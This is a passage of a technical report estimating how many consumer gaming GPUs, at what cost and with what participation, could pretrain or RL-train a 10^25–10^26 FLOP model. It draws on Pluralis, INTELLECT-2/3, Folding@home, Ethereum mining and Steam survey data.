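We can also estimate the number of cards from a real group of machines, for which Avraham and colleagues measured 3.08 × 10^22 FLOP over 40 days. A run of 10^25 FLOP is about 325 times as large. Finishing it in 100 days would take 130 groups of the same size, or about 13,500 cards.

This is less than half of 29,000 because the Pluralis-8B cards were faster, with an average rated speed 2.3 times that of an RTX 4090. Matching their total speed would take about 31,000 RTX 4090s. The difference between 31,000 and 29,000 is mainly because the run began with fewer machines. Both estimates depend on the same run's MFU, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation. It mainly shows that slow periods and machines leaving over 40 days didn't change the average much.

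The larger group would also need Pluralis to supply 5,700 stable, well-connected cards if the company's share stayed the same. If these were RTX PRO 6000s, as the rated speeds suggest, renting them for 100 days would cost $26 million at the $1.89 an hour that Luo and colleagues list for August 2026, which is more than the H100s would cost for the entire run. A coalition would have to let volunteers run most of those stages, which Pluralis-8B didn't test.

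### Cards lent for part of the day

If owners lend their cards for eight hours a day, the project needs three times as many cards, or about 88,000 for 10^25 FLOP and 880,000 for 10^26. It also needs owners spread across time zones, or too many cards will be online at some hours and too few at others.

Tripling the number of cards is enough only if a returning card can start useful work almost immediately. With Pluralis-8B's seven-hour joining procedure, the project would need more than 600,000 cards for 10^25 FLOP.

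### Matching a model trained in a data center

Our central estimate for statistical efficiency is one third, so the project needs three times the compute to match the quality of a model trained in a data center. It can run three times as long or add cards, but extra cards form more replicas, which lowers the efficiency further.

Epoch AI's rule, in which compute rises as the number of replicas to the power 0.195, gives an idea of the difference. With 100 cards per replica, the number of cards N for a 100-day run has to satisfy:

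N = 29,000 × (N ÷ 100)^0.195

Matching the data center's model would take about 115,000 cards in 1,150 replicas, which together use four times the data center's compute. The original 29,000 cards, in only 290 replicas, could instead match it in about 300 days. The table applies the same calculation to other durations. A run needs three times as many cards if they are lent eight hours a day than if they are always online.

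| RTX 4090s needed | 30 days | 100 days | 365 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP at single-computer speed | 21,000 | 6,400 | 1,800 |
| 10^25 FLOP, always online | 97,000 | 29,000 | 8,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP, eight hours a day | 290,000 | 88,000 | 24,000 |
| 10^25 quality, always online | 520,000 | 115,000 | 23,000 |
| 10^25 quality, eight hours a day | 1,550,000 | 350,000 | 69,000 |
| 10^26 FLOP, always online | 970,000 | 290,000 | 80,000 |
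| 10^26 FLOP, eight hours a day | 2,900,000 | 880,000 | 240,000 |

The rows marked "quality" are for a model as good as one that a data center trained with 10^25 FLOP. These rows don't include any loss from compressing activations. If compression wasted half of the compute, the number of always-online cards needed to finish in 100 days would rise from 115,000 to about 270,000.

By this rule, matching the quality of a data center's 10^26 FLOP model in 100 days would take about 1.8 million cards, assuming 150 cards per replica. That is 12,000 replicas, but the study behind the rule tested only eight. The result is better read as a sign that 100 days is too short for a run of that size.

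Six months is probably the most realistic length for a run, since companies rarely train for longer. Matching the quality of a 10^25 FLOP run in that time would take about 55,000 cards that are always online, or 160,000 lent for eight hours a day.

### Which assumptions matter most

Each row of this table changes one assumption in the 29,000-card estimate and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Favorable value | Cards | Unfavorable value | Cards |
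|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 365 days | 8,000 | 30 days | 97,000 |
| MFU | 40% | 18,000 | 10% | 70,000 |
| Type of card | RTX 5090 | 23,000 | RTX 5070 Ti | 55,000 |
| Availability | Always online | 29,000 | Eight hours a day | 88,000 |
| Statistical efficiency | 50% | 58,000 | 20% | 146,000 |
| Compression of activations | No loss | 29,000 | Half of compute wasted | 58,000 |

Duration makes the largest difference and is the only assumption in the table that organizers can choose freely. A longer run also needs fewer replicas, so it uses less total compute as well as fewer cards.

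Statistical efficiency is the most important technical uncertainty. Even its favorable value doubles the 29,000 estimate, which ignores it. MFU is the second most important. Organizers can raise MFU by exchanging updates less often, but that lowers statistical efficiency by making each operation less useful.

An RTX 5090 does the work of 2.4 RTX 5070 Tis at the same MFU, but the type of card matters less than gamers might expect because a project that depends on volunteers has to accept a mix. Some slower cards could have too little memory to take part even if they are fast enough.

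These uncertainties multiply. Matching the data center's model in 100 days would take 35,000 RTX 4090s with 40% MFU, cards that are always online and 50% statistical efficiency. It would take about a million with 10% MFU, cards online eight hours a day and 20% statistical efficiency.

### What the H100s would cost

At 40% MFU, about 2,900 H100s would complete 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. Each H100 would do the work of ten RTX 4090s. Its rated speed is only six times as high, but the gaming cards would run at a lower MFU.

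The 40% assumption is in line with what large companies achieve. Gensyn, a company building a network for decentralized training, gives 38% to 43% for Llama 3.1 405B and 32% to 36% for GPT-4 in its essay *GPT@home*.

Luo and colleagues price H100 rental at $3.25 an hour. A 10^25 FLOP run takes about 7 million H100-hours, so it would cost $23 million, and a 10^26 FLOP run would cost $230 million. At their other rental prices and the same MFU, 10^25 FLOP would cost $28 million on H200s and $40 million on A100s. Covenant-class servers, each with eight B200s and priced at $50 an hour per server, would lower the cost to about $19 million.

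These prices cover one successful run. Both the developer and a coalition of gamers would also pay for data, staff, test runs and failed attempts.

### Buying, renting or only powering the gaming cards

The cost of the gaming cards depends on who already owns them. The table's middle column assumes a statistical efficiency of one third and a run three times as long, except for the H100s, which don't need the extra compute.

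| Way of paying | 10^25 FLOP | Matching 10^25 quality | 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying RTX 4090s at $1,599 | $47 million | $47 million | $470 million |
| Using RTX 5090s at $0.31 an hour | $17 million | $51 million | $170 million |
| Renting RTX 5090s at $0.79 an hour | $43 million | $130 million | $430 million |
| Paying only for electricity at $0.20 per kWh | $8 million | $25 million | $84 million |
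| Renting H100s at $3.25 an hour | $23 million | $23 million | $230 million |

**Buying.** The purchase price in the table is based on the RTX 4090's 2022 launch price. Buying RTX 5090s at their 2025 launch price of $1,999 would cost about the same, $46 million, because the project would need fewer of them. Both figures are probably too low for late 2026, and every additional $500 per card would add about $15 million. Both also leave out the rest of each computer, including the 72 GB of main memory that offloading would require. The project could recover part of the money by selling the cards afterward, but it would have to raise the full amount first.

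Rented RTX 4090s would do 10^25 FLOP more cheaply than the H100s only if they cost less than 33 cents an hour each. To train a model as good as the H100s' for the same money, they would have to cost less than 11 cents an hour. No owner could profitably rent out a card at that price, because electricity alone for a 600-watt computer costs 12 cents an hour at the rate in the table.

The $0.31 rate for an RTX 5090 is Luo and colleagues' estimate for their own hardware, not a market price. The RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card of the same generation, has 2.4 times the rated speed and rents publicly for $1.89 an hour. At the same price per unit of speed, an RTX 5090 would rent for roughly $0.79 an hour. Actual rents could be lower, since the RTX 5090 has only a third of the memory.

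NVIDIA's license also makes renting harder. Since late 2017, the license for its GeForce drivers, the software that operates its gaming cards, has prohibited data center use except for blockchain processing. This shouldn't affect gamers who train at home, but a company that filled a warehouse with gaming cards would risk violating the license. Some services rent out RTX 4090s anyway, though a project needing tens of thousands couldn't count on that supply.

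**Electricity.** We assume each machine draws 600 watts, with 450 for the card and 150 for the rest of the computer. For 10^25 FLOP, 29,000 machines would draw 17.5 megawatts and use 42 gigawatt-hours over 100 days. For 10^26 FLOP, the figures are 175 megawatts and 420 gigawatt-hours. The true figures may be somewhat lower, because a card uses less power while waiting for data.

The H100s would use about 10 gigawatt-hours, assuming 1,400 watts for each one, including its share of the server and cooling. The gaming cards would use about four times as much electricity for the same number of operations, and about 13 times as much for a model of the same quality.

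Each owner would use 1,440 kilowatt-hours of electricity in 100 days and pay about $290. The 300-day run would cost each owner about $860. An enthusiast might accept that, especially in winter, when the heat is useful.

Together, though, volunteers would pay at least as much as it costs to rent the better hardware. At a statistical efficiency of one third, their combined electricity bill would exceed the price of the H100 run if they paid more than 18 cents per kilowatt-hour. A group that wanted the model as cheaply as possible would do better to pool the same money and rent a data center.

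### Why cheap cards don't make a cheap run

The best evidence against this conclusion is Puro-2B, which was trained for less than $6,900. At the same cost per operation, a run of 10^25 FLOP would cost $4.1 million, less than a fifth of the price of the H100s. Schultheis and Alistarh also consider gaming cards very competitive in computing speed per dollar.

At the prices Luo and colleagues use, a dollar buys 2.2 times as much rated 16-bit computing on an RTX 5090 as on an H100, which explains part of the difference. The rest comes from how efficiently they used the cards. With 8-bit arithmetic, each card delivered about 2.1 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s, almost its full 16-bit rated speed, while we assumed the H100s would reach 40% of theirs. A data center that trained in 8-bit would also exceed 40%, so the comparison favors the gaming cards.

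Most of the savings disappear when the cards are in separate homes. At 24% MFU, each RTX 5090 delivers about a quarter of what it did in the Puro-2B cluster, and the cost of 10^25 FLOP rises from $4.1 million to $17 million. At a statistical efficiency of one third, the cost triples to $51 million. Running the cards in 8-bit wouldn't help much if the network were already limiting their speed.

At $0.31 an hour, RTX 5090s would be cheaper than H100s for training a model of the same quality if MFU multiplied by statistical efficiency exceeded 0.18. An MFU of 36% and a statistical efficiency of 50% would just reach this break-even point. Our central estimates, 24% and one third, give 0.08.

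The hourly rate would also be hard for a coalition to achieve. Luo and colleagues put the cost of an eight-card server at $1,763 a month, or about $106,000 over five years. The rate is low because they assume the server stays in use for all five years, and a 100-day run takes up only about a twentieth of that time. If a project bought RTX 5090s at launch price, used them for 100 days and couldn't resell them, each card would cost $0.83 an hour before electricity.

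The cost per token rose as the cluster grew, even in one building. Training Puro-2B cost about $4.20 per billion tokens in the first phase, with 24 cards, and about $5.30 in the second, with 96. Luo and colleagues don't claim that their results extend to larger models. They expect that a bigger model or cluster would need a new design for communication and memory, and they name the RTX 5090's memory as a likely bottleneck.

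Much of the paper's headline saving also has little to do with gaming cards. Luo and colleagues estimate that Qwen2-1.5B cost about $84,000 to train, 19 times as much as their $4,400 version of Puro-2B, which slightly outperformed it on average. But by our calculation Puro-2B also used about a sixth of the compute, so its cost per operation was only 3.3 times lower. Better data and training methods probably explain most of the reduction in compute, and a team with H100s could use them too. For example, in the paper's matched tests, a change to the Muon optimizer reduced the compute needed to reach the same loss by 16%.

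Puro-2B is good evidence that a small lab can save money by putting gaming cards in its own servers, but it doesn't show that a frontier-scale run would be cheap on cards in people's homes.

### Other estimates

The closest published estimate uses Folding@home, a project in which volunteers' computers simulate proteins for medical research. At its peak in 2020, it reached 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Epoch AI multiplied this by 100 days and got about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, enough for two runs of 10^25 FLOP.

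We estimate that half that amount of compute would take 29,000 cards, yet Gensyn reports that Folding@home needed 2 million devices. The main reason is that those devices were much slower, averaging about 1.2 × 10^12 FLOP/s, while an RTX 4090 delivers about 4 × 10^13 useful FLOP/s at 24% MFU. Many of the volunteers' machines were ordinary computers, and protein simulations don't use tensor cores the way training does.

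Epoch AI's estimate also counts all of the network's throughput as useful training work. If 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s were instead the rated speed of a group of gaming cards, they would complete 5 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days at 24% MFU. At a statistical efficiency of one third, the model would match one that a data center trained with 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less than a tenth of the published figure. Epoch AI discusses the loss from separate replicas elsewhere in the article but doesn't apply it here.

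Gensyn used the same peak for Folding@home but reached a more pessimistic conclusion, because it compared that peak with the rated speeds of data centers. GPT-4's cluster of 20,000 A100s was rated at 6.28 × 10^18 FLOP/s, about three times the peak by Gensyn's count. The cluster for Llama 3.1 405B was rated at about seven times the peak.

The two comparisons are closer than they seem. At the 32% to 36% utilization Gensyn gives for GPT-4, the model's training cluster delivered about 2.1 × 10^18 useful FLOP/s, slightly less than Folding@home's peak of 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s. Whether Folding@home was large enough to train GPT-4 therefore depends on whether that peak counts as rated speed or as useful work. A coalition of 29,000 RTX 4090s would have a rated speed of twice Folding@home's peak but would deliver only half that peak in useful training.

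## Reinforcement learning on consumer cards

After pretraining, companies train their models further with reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems and learns from the attempts that succeed. Gaming cards suit this stage better than pretraining because most of the work is generating attempts. A machine that can hold the whole model can do this without exchanging data with other machines.

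### How the work divides

In the usual method for problems with checkable answers, the model attempts the same problem several times, and a program scores each attempt, for example 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Training subtracts the group's average from each score, then makes the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and the tokens in below-average attempts less likely.

A worker needs only the problems and a copy of the model's weights. If the worker goes offline, the project loses a few unfinished attempts. A central cluster calculates the gradients and updates the weights, so the slow links between homes never carry gradients.

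The workers' weights can also be slightly out of date. In asynchronous RL, workers keep generating attempts with an older version of the model while the cluster trains the next one. A correct solution from the older version is still useful to learn from. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter model. Its scores rose as quickly with workers up to four steps behind as with no delay.

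### One cycle of INTELLECT-2

INTELLECT-2 was Prime Intellect's test of this approach at a larger scale. It started from QwQ-32B, an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters that had already learned to reason through math and coding problems. A cycle in the run with shorter attempts went as follows:

1. The cluster sent the new weights, 62 GB in all, to the workers through relay servers. This took 14 minutes on average.
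2. Workers generated 16 attempts at each problem. They compared math answers with known solutions and ran tests on code. The first results arrived about 10 minutes after the weights had gone out.
3. Separate machines called validators checked that the workers had run the right model, usually within a minute. About 22 minutes after the broadcast, the cluster had enough approved attempts for a batch.
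4. The cluster trained on 4,096 attempts, which took about 22 minutes, and published the next weights.

These stages overlapped, so the cluster's GPUs were rarely idle even though each batch came from weights two steps old.

The broadcast needed about 590 Mbit/s per worker. At 100 Mbit/s, downloading 62 GB takes 83 minutes (our calculation), so a worker on a typical home connection would be nearly four steps behind before it generated anything.

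Generation used 4 to 4.5 times as much compute as training, so the workers did about 80% of the total. One reason is that the cluster discarded groups of attempts with identical scores, which teach the model nothing, and waited for more. Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter and training on it takes 6, so if the ratio counts actual arithmetic, workers generated at least 12 tokens for every one the cluster trained on (our calculation). That would mean the cluster discarded most of the attempts, so the ratio may partly reflect the GPUs' rated speeds rather than the arithmetic they performed.

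### Checking the workers

Checking generated text is easier than judging a pretraining update by its effect on the model. With a method called TOPLOC, a worker records a compact fingerprint of the model's internal results every 32 tokens as it generates an attempt. A validator then runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and compares fingerprints. This is up to 100 times faster than generating the text, because the validator already has all the tokens and can process them together instead of one at a time. TOPLOC tolerates small differences between GPUs but detects altered models and models stored in fewer bits.

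Other checks stop workers from choosing easy problems or ending attempts early to save effort. Workers don't know which attempts the validators will examine, and a worker that fails a check loses its place and forfeits a payment.

The scores are the weak point in the checks that Jaghouar and colleagues describe. A reported score only has to fall within allowed limits, so the checks wouldn't catch a worker that marked its own wrong answer as correct. The organizers could catch this by rescoring the answers, at least for math, where rescoring takes little computing.

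### What INTELLECT-2 achieved

The model improved only slightly over QwQ-32B. Its score rose from 76.6% to 78.8% on the 2024 AIME, a math competition, and from 66.1% to 67.8% on a coding benchmark. It rose a tenth of a point on the 2025 AIME and fell from 83.4% to 81.5% on a test of following instructions. The model also failed to learn to keep its reasoning to a requested length, one of the run's goals.

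Jaghouar and colleagues attribute the small gains to the extensive RL that QwQ-32B had already been through. The run is good evidence that scattered workers can keep a training cluster supplied, but weak evidence about how much a model can learn this way.

It is also unclear how much gaming cards contributed. Epoch AI counts more than 800 nodes. The launch announcement, Prime Intellect's *INTELLECT-2*, said that a machine with four RTX 3090s was enough to take part and that weaker machines would get problems with shorter reasoning limits. But TBPN Digest's *Prime Intellect launches INTELLECT-2, a 32B reasoning model trained across the globe* (2025) describes the hardware as H100s and A100s and says gaming cards would join in the next run.

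### Fourteen Macs and one data-center GPU

A 2026 experiment at Pluralis gives clearer evidence about consumer hardware, although it used Macs rather than gaming GPUs. Miahi's *RL Post-Training on Macs* describes training an 8.3-billion-parameter mixture of experts to answer biomedical questions by searching a collection of research papers. Fourteen Macs in four countries generated all the model's attempts over ordinary internet connections, and a single B200 trained the model on them. On questions the model hadn't seen, its success rate on a single attempt rose from 29% to 63%.

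Part of this gain came from the model learning to use the search tool. It searched on 22% of the unseen questions at first and 83% by the end. Miahi didn't report the success rate of an equivalent run inside a data center, so the result shows that the system works, but not whether the model learned as well as it would have there.

The experiment largely solved the download problem. The B200 kept the weights in 32-bit form, while the Macs used 8-bit copies. RL changes each weight so slightly that its rounded 8-bit value usually stays the same. The B200 therefore sent only the values that had changed, about 0.55% of all the weights in a typical update. The median update was 82 MB instead of 9 GB. With the same proportional savings, updates to an 8-bit copy of a 32-billion-parameter model would be about 290 MB and take 23 seconds to download at 100 Mbit/s (our calculation).

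A Mac that joined partway through was generating with current weights after 124 seconds, whereas the procedure for adding a new card in Pluralis-8B took seven hours. A gaming card lent for one evening could therefore spend nearly all of that time on useful work.

The Macs and the B200 assign slightly different probabilities to the same token because of the different hardware and the 8-bit weights. Large differences can destabilize training, so the B200 ignored a token if the two probabilities differed by more than 0.2 and training on it would have pushed them further apart. In a test before training, the probabilities differed by that much for only 0.08% of tokens, compared with 0.03% when one data-center GPU handled both generation and training.

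Many gaming cards could probably do the Macs' job, since the 8-bit weights take only about 8.4 GB. *AReaL-Hex* (2025) found that asynchronous RL on a mix of GPU types could outperform a single type for models of up to 14 billion parameters.

### Why INTELLECT-3 used one cluster

Prime Intellect trained its next model, INTELLECT-3, on 512 H200s in a single cluster. The model is a mixture of experts with 106 billion parameters, built on Z.ai's GLM-4.5-Air base model (Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues, 2025, *INTELLECT-3*). It scored 88.0% on the 2025 AIME, against 82.0% for Z.ai's own finished version of that model. The work took two months, including preliminary experiments.

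The RL stage would have been possible to divide in principle, since 16 servers trained the model while another 44 generated attempts. We infer several reasons for keeping them together:

- **Speed of updates.** The cluster finished a step about every 25 minutes, and workers switched to the new weights in the middle of an attempt. Without this switching, steps took more than twice as long. At INTELLECT-2's broadcast speed, sending 212 GB of 16-bit weights would take 48 minutes (our calculation). Sending only changed values might have solved this.
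- **Running code.** Many tasks required the model to write and test software. The coding tasks alone used more than 4,000 isolated environments at once, and slow responses would have left GPUs waiting.
- **Stability.** Even with identical weights, the programs for training and generation gave different probabilities, and runs could crash after several days unless the team corrected for this. More varied hardware would make such problems harder to control.
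- **Supervised training.** Before RL, the model trained on example answers in two stages, the first of which used about 217 billion tokens (our total). This kind of training works like pretraining and needs fast links between GPUs.

A single cluster was probably also simpler to manage. The choice suggests that a company with experience of both methods saw more benefit in fast connections than in extra volunteers, though it doesn't show that scattered RL had failed.

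### Memory needed to generate attempts

Generation needs much less memory than pretraining because a worker stores no gradients or optimizer data. The table shows the memory needed for the weights alone and the minimum number of 24 GB cards needed to hold them (our calculation).

| Model size | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit | Cards at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | 64 GB | 32 GB | 16 GB | 1 |
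| 106 billion | 212 GB | 106 GB | 53 GB | 3 |
| 290 billion | 580 GB | 290 GB | 145 GB | 7 |
| 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 1,000 GB | 500 GB | 21 |

A 32-billion-parameter model fits on one RTX 4090 only in 4-bit form. INTELLECT-2 used 16-bit weights, and its validators would have rejected a 4-bit copy. A coalition would have to design its checks and training around 4-bit workers. Their probabilities would probably differ from the trainer's more than the 8-bit Macs' probabilities do.

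The card also has to store intermediate results for every token processed so far (the KV cache), which the model uses to generate the next token. For a model with QwQ-32B's dimensions, this takes about 0.26 MB per token in 16-bit numbers. The 8 GB left on an RTX 4090 would hold about six attempts averaging 5,000 tokens each (our calculation).

Memory also limits speed. An RTX 4090 has to read all the weights and the cache to add one token to each attempt, and it can do this about 42 times a second. Six simultaneous attempts would therefore produce at most 250 tokens a second, using 10% of the card's rated 16-bit speed. At that rate, generating tokens with 10^25 FLOP in 100 days would take at least 72,000 cards, compared with 29,000 for pretraining (our calculation).

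Data-center GPUs have the same problem, so gaming cards compete better here than in pretraining. An H100 takes about as long as an RTX 4090 to read its full memory but has room for eight times as many attempts, so it would do the work of about eight 4090s. In pretraining, an H100 does the work of ten 4090s, or thirty if the coalition has to match a data center's quality (our calculation).

Each copy of a larger model needs GPUs in several homes. Prime Intellect built software for this as part of SYNTHETIC-2, a 2025 project that generated four million solutions to reasoning problems as training data. The machines form a pipeline, in which the last stage picks a token and sends it back to the first stage to begin the next token (Prime Intellect, *SYNTHETIC-2*, 2025).

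According to Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025), 1,253 GPUs took part in the project over three days, including many RTX 3090s and 4090s. But 736 were H100s or H200s, so gaming cards supplied at most about a tenth of the total rated speed (our calculation). The published example setup for the largest model, DeepSeek-R1, used either one server with eight H200s or two servers with eight A100s or H100s each. The project therefore provides little evidence that gaming cards can generate text with a model of that size.

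Transfer delays would be a serious problem for long chains of cards. If each transfer took 40 milliseconds, a trillion-parameter model on 21 cards would need 0.84 seconds per token, and a 10,000-token attempt would take 2.3 hours. The 290-billion-parameter example on seven cards would take 47 minutes (our calculation). The cards could work on other attempts in the meantime, but each attempt needs memory for its cache. At INTELLECT-2's pace, the trillion-parameter attempts would be about six training steps out of date when they finished.

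### How much of a frontier run this could cover

RL can't replace pretraining, because it needs a model that already solves some of the problems. If every attempt fails, the scores are identical and the model learns nothing. INTELLECT-2, INTELLECT-3 and the Mac experiment all started from models that other companies had trained. A coalition could also download an open model, but then it would be improving a model that someone else had trained.

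It would also need a large training cluster. Fourteen Macs were enough to keep one B200 busy. At that ratio, 29,000 workers would need about 2,100 B200s, which alone could complete a 10^25 FLOP pretraining run in about two months at 40% MFU (our calculation). Harder problems would need more workers per GPU because more attempts would fail.

Little public evidence shows how much frontier training compute goes to RL. In *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, Epoch AI expects much of the compute in a future 10-gigawatt training run to go to RL attempts and synthetic data, but gives no percentage. If RL took half of a 10^25 FLOP run and workers did 80% of that half, gaming cards could do 40% of the total without sharing gradients. Pretraining would still take 5 × 10^24 FLOP, about ten times as much as Covenant-72B used (our calculation).

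## Whether enough cards could be brought together

A 100-day run of 10^25 FLOP needs about 29,000 RTX 4090s that are always online, and matching a data center's model in that time needs about 115,000. People have pooled more graphics cards than that before, but for work that required much less of each card.

### Folding@home

The protein-simulation project Folding@home is the largest volunteer computing effort so far. *SARS-CoV-2 Simulations Go Exascale to Capture Spike Opening and Reveal Cryptic Pockets* (Zimmerman, Porter and colleagues, 2021) reports that when the project turned to the coronavirus in early 2020, it grew from about 30,000 active devices to more than a million in under three months. Its reported speed peaked that April at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP/s, the figure Epoch AI used in its estimate.

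The peak figure overstates the available computing power in two ways. *Folding@Home Reaches Exascale* (Shilov, 2020) explains that the project's website counted every device that had returned work in the previous 50 days, so it included some that had already stopped. The website also gave speeds in "x86-equivalent" FLOP/s. A participant in the project's forum thread *Over 2 exaflops!* explains that this unit counts the operations an ordinary processor would need to do the GPU's work. The conversion roughly doubles the number for GPUs.

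Zimmerman and colleagues counted only devices that took part within a three-day window. They found about 280,000 GPUs and 4.8 million processor cores. The first and third speeds in the table are published figures, and we calculated the rest.

| Way of counting | Speed (FLOP/s) | Total in 100 days (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Reported peak, x86-equivalent | 2.43 × 10^18 | 2.1 × 10^25 |
| Reported peak, actual operations | about 1.2 × 10^18 | 1.0 × 10^25 |
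| Three-day count, x86-equivalent | 1.01 × 10^18 | 8.7 × 10^24 |
| Three-day count, actual operations | about 0.5 × 10^18 | 4.6 × 10^24 |

Training compute is measured in operations actually performed, so Folding@home at its peak was equivalent to between half and all of a 10^25 FLOP training run. The lower figure is probably too low, because Zimmerman and colleagues deliberately assumed slow hardware. They assumed each GPU performed 1.67 trillion operations a second, a third of what a GTX 980 from 2014 can do.

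A training run would also have to hold that speed for 100 days. Folding@home was still reporting 2.11 × 10^18 FLOP/s sometime before NVIDIA's RTX 30 cards came out in September 2020, even though volunteers had been leaving. A later post in *Over 2 exaflops!* says the number of NVIDIA GPUs had jumped from 220,000 to 423,000 in two weeks, entirely on Linux machines, while every other group was shrinking. The poster suspected that the new GPUs belonged to a company's test farm. By October 2025, the project had fallen to about 1% of its peak speed.

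### Why protein simulations convert poorly

Folding@home divides its simulations into independent work units. A volunteer's computer contacts the project's servers when it starts a unit and again when it finishes, tens of minutes to a few days later. If the computer drops out before finishing, the project sends the unit to another volunteer.

Folding@home received about 6 terabytes of results an hour at its peak, according to TechSpot's *Folding@home project passes 2.4 ExaFLOPS, more than the top 500 supercomputers combined* (2020). Across a million devices, that is an average upload of 13 kilobits a second each. A gaming card holding two layers of the 290-billion-parameter example would have to upload about 1,800 times as much, even with 100-fold compression (our calculation). Most Folding@home computers could have been useful even on a poor connection, but a training run would have to turn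 away any computer with one.

Newer cards make up for some of this, because training can use their tensor cores. At Pluralis-8B's 24% MFU, an RTX 4090 does about 24 times as many useful operations a second as Zimmerman and colleagues assumed for a GPU in 2020. About 13,000 RTX 4090s would match the bottom row of the table, and 280,000 would complete nearly 10^26 FLOP in 100 days (our calculation). A training project could therefore manage with far fewer people than Folding@home had, if they had much better computers.

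### Mining for pay

The closest precedent for paying people to pool gaming cards is Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network. Until September 2022, it rewarded people for using their computers to solve the puzzles that secured its transactions, and graphics cards solved these puzzles well. Gensyn reports that at its peak the network used electricity at a rate of about 70 terawatt-hours a year across "several million GPUs."

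Those two numbers are hard to reconcile. Seventy terawatt-hours a year is an average of 8 gigawatts, or 1,600 watts for each of 5 million cards. At a more plausible 300 watts for a card and its share of the computer, the network would have had 27 million cards (our calculation). Either the energy figure is too high or the card count is too low, but even 3 million cards would be about 100 times the 29,000 needed here.

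Ethereum mining shows that regular pay can bring in far more cards than goodwill can. But each card could mine on its own, with little memory and hardly any internet traffic. Of today's four most common gaming cards with at least 24 GB of memory, only the RTX 3090 was on sale when mining ended. Gensyn's count also doesn't separate gamers' computers from commercial mining farms, where one owner might run thousands of cards.

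Bitcoin's network is much larger, but its hardware couldn't train a model. Epoch AI values the network's infrastructure at $30 billion. It multiplied the network's speed, about 943 × 10^18 hashes a second (a hash is one attempt at the mining puzzle), by the mining company IREN's estimate that new capacity costs $30 million for every 10^18 hashes a second.

We calculate from IREN's assumptions that about $19 million of each $30 million pays for mining machines and $11 million for power and buildings. The machines' chips can compute only Bitcoin's hash function, so nearly two-thirds of the $30 billion would go to hardware that is useless for training. The comparison is therefore about money, and Epoch AI reasons that $30 billion would pay for a gigawatt-scale AI site, which could complete a run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP. Anyone with that much to spend on training would have no reason to buy gaming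 cards.

### How many gaming PCs qualify

The best public evidence on who owns which card is the monthly hardware survey of Steam, Valve's online game store. The table lists the main gaming cards with 24 GB or more of memory, using the September 2026 results (Valve, 2026). The survey gives only percentages, so for the last column we assume that 100 million computers use Steam, a round number we chose ourselves.

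| Card | Memory (GB) | Share of computers | Number of cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 24 | 0.65% | 650,000 |
| RTX 5090 | 32 | 0.38% | 380,000 |
| RTX 3090 | 24 | 0.32% | 320,000 |
| AMD RX 7900 XTX | 24 | 0.42% | 420,000 |
| Total | | 1.77% | 1,770,000 |

The survey's separate breakdown by memory size gives a much higher total of 6.9% for 24 GB and 32 GB together, but it is less reliable than the list of card models. The 24 GB share was 5.5% in September but 2.32% in November, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Az RTX 5070 lett a legnépszerűbb videókártya* (2026). TechPowerUp's *Steam Hardware Survey* (2026) points out that the figures for other memory sizes also moved sharply in November, while the card models barely changed, and suggests a reporting bug. Valve has admitted to an earlier reporting bug, according to Tom's Hardware's *Valve says it misreported VRAM capacity on some graphics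 cards*.

The figures for card models aren't exact either. They cover only users who opt in, the September sample had an unusually large number of Chinese users, and the table leaves out rarer cards. Still, one to two million qualifying gaming cards seems a reasonable estimate.

Pluralis-8B ran only on NVIDIA cards, and excluding AMD cards reduces the total to 1.35 million. The NVIDIA cards' combined rated speed equals that of about 1.27 million RTX 4090s, since the faster RTX 5090s nearly make up for the slower RTX 3090s. If they all trained around the clock at 24% MFU, they would deliver about 5 × 10^19 useful FLOP/s. That is a sixth of what Epoch AI estimates for Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site (our calculation).

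For 10^25 FLOP, a coalition would need only a small part of this supply. The 29,000 cards are about 2% of it, and the 115,000 needed to match a data center's model are 9%, or 28% if owners lent their cards for eight hours a day. For 10^26 FLOP, the RTX 4090 and 3090 probably have too little memory to hold one layer, so the coalition would need 230,000 RTX 5090s, which is 61% of all those in the table (our calculation).

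Even 2% would be a high participation rate for volunteers. If Steam also had 100 million computers in 2020, Folding@home's 280,000 GPUs were equivalent to 0.28% of them. The same rate among today's 1.35 million cards would give a project about 3,800, or an eighth of what it needs (our calculation). People who buy expensive cards may be keener than average to join, but the pandemic also helped Folding@home attract volunteers.

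Many owners of suitable cards would first have to add main memory. With offloading, an RTX 4090 that holds one layer of the example needs about 35 GB of it. The most common amount in the September survey was 32 GB, and only 6.6% of computers had 48 GB or more (our calculation), though that share is surely higher among owners of top cards. Storing the optimizer's data in 16 bits would halve the requirement, at some risk to training. Slow upload speeds would exclude more homes.

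Pluralis's Node0 has attracted the most consumer cards of any pretraining run so far, about 1,700. Pluralis-8B had stricter requirements, and computers at only 612 internet addresses tried to join it. Pluralis didn't need tens of thousands of cards, so these numbers don't show how many it could have found with a larger campaign.

### What owners would have to earn

Running a 600-watt computer for eight hours a night costs 96 cents at $0.20 per kilowatt-hour, or $96 over 100 nights. For an owner who sleeps through those hours, the other drawbacks are small, mainly noise and some wear on the card. An owner who keeps the card online all day can't play games on it and would presumably want much higher payment.

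If 88,000 owners lent their cards at night for $1 each per night plus electricity, the project would pay them $17 million over 100 nights for 10^25 FLOP. Renting H100s for the same amount of computation would cost $23 million, but would be cheaper if owners wanted more than about $1.65 a night. To match a data center's model by running three times as long, the project would pay $52 million even at $1 a night (our calculation). Paying gamers could make sense only if they asked for very little, or if the project's organizers cared more about who trained the model than about what it cost.

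A project can reward contributors before it has any income by creating its own tokens, which they can sell or keep in the hope that they rise in value. Gensyn explains that such networks give early contributors outsized rewards, which can shrink once the network is large enough to be viable. It says the main danger is paying for a large supply of computing that nobody wants to buy. Electricity companies don't accept the tokens, so contributors can cover their costs only if someone else buys the tokens from them.

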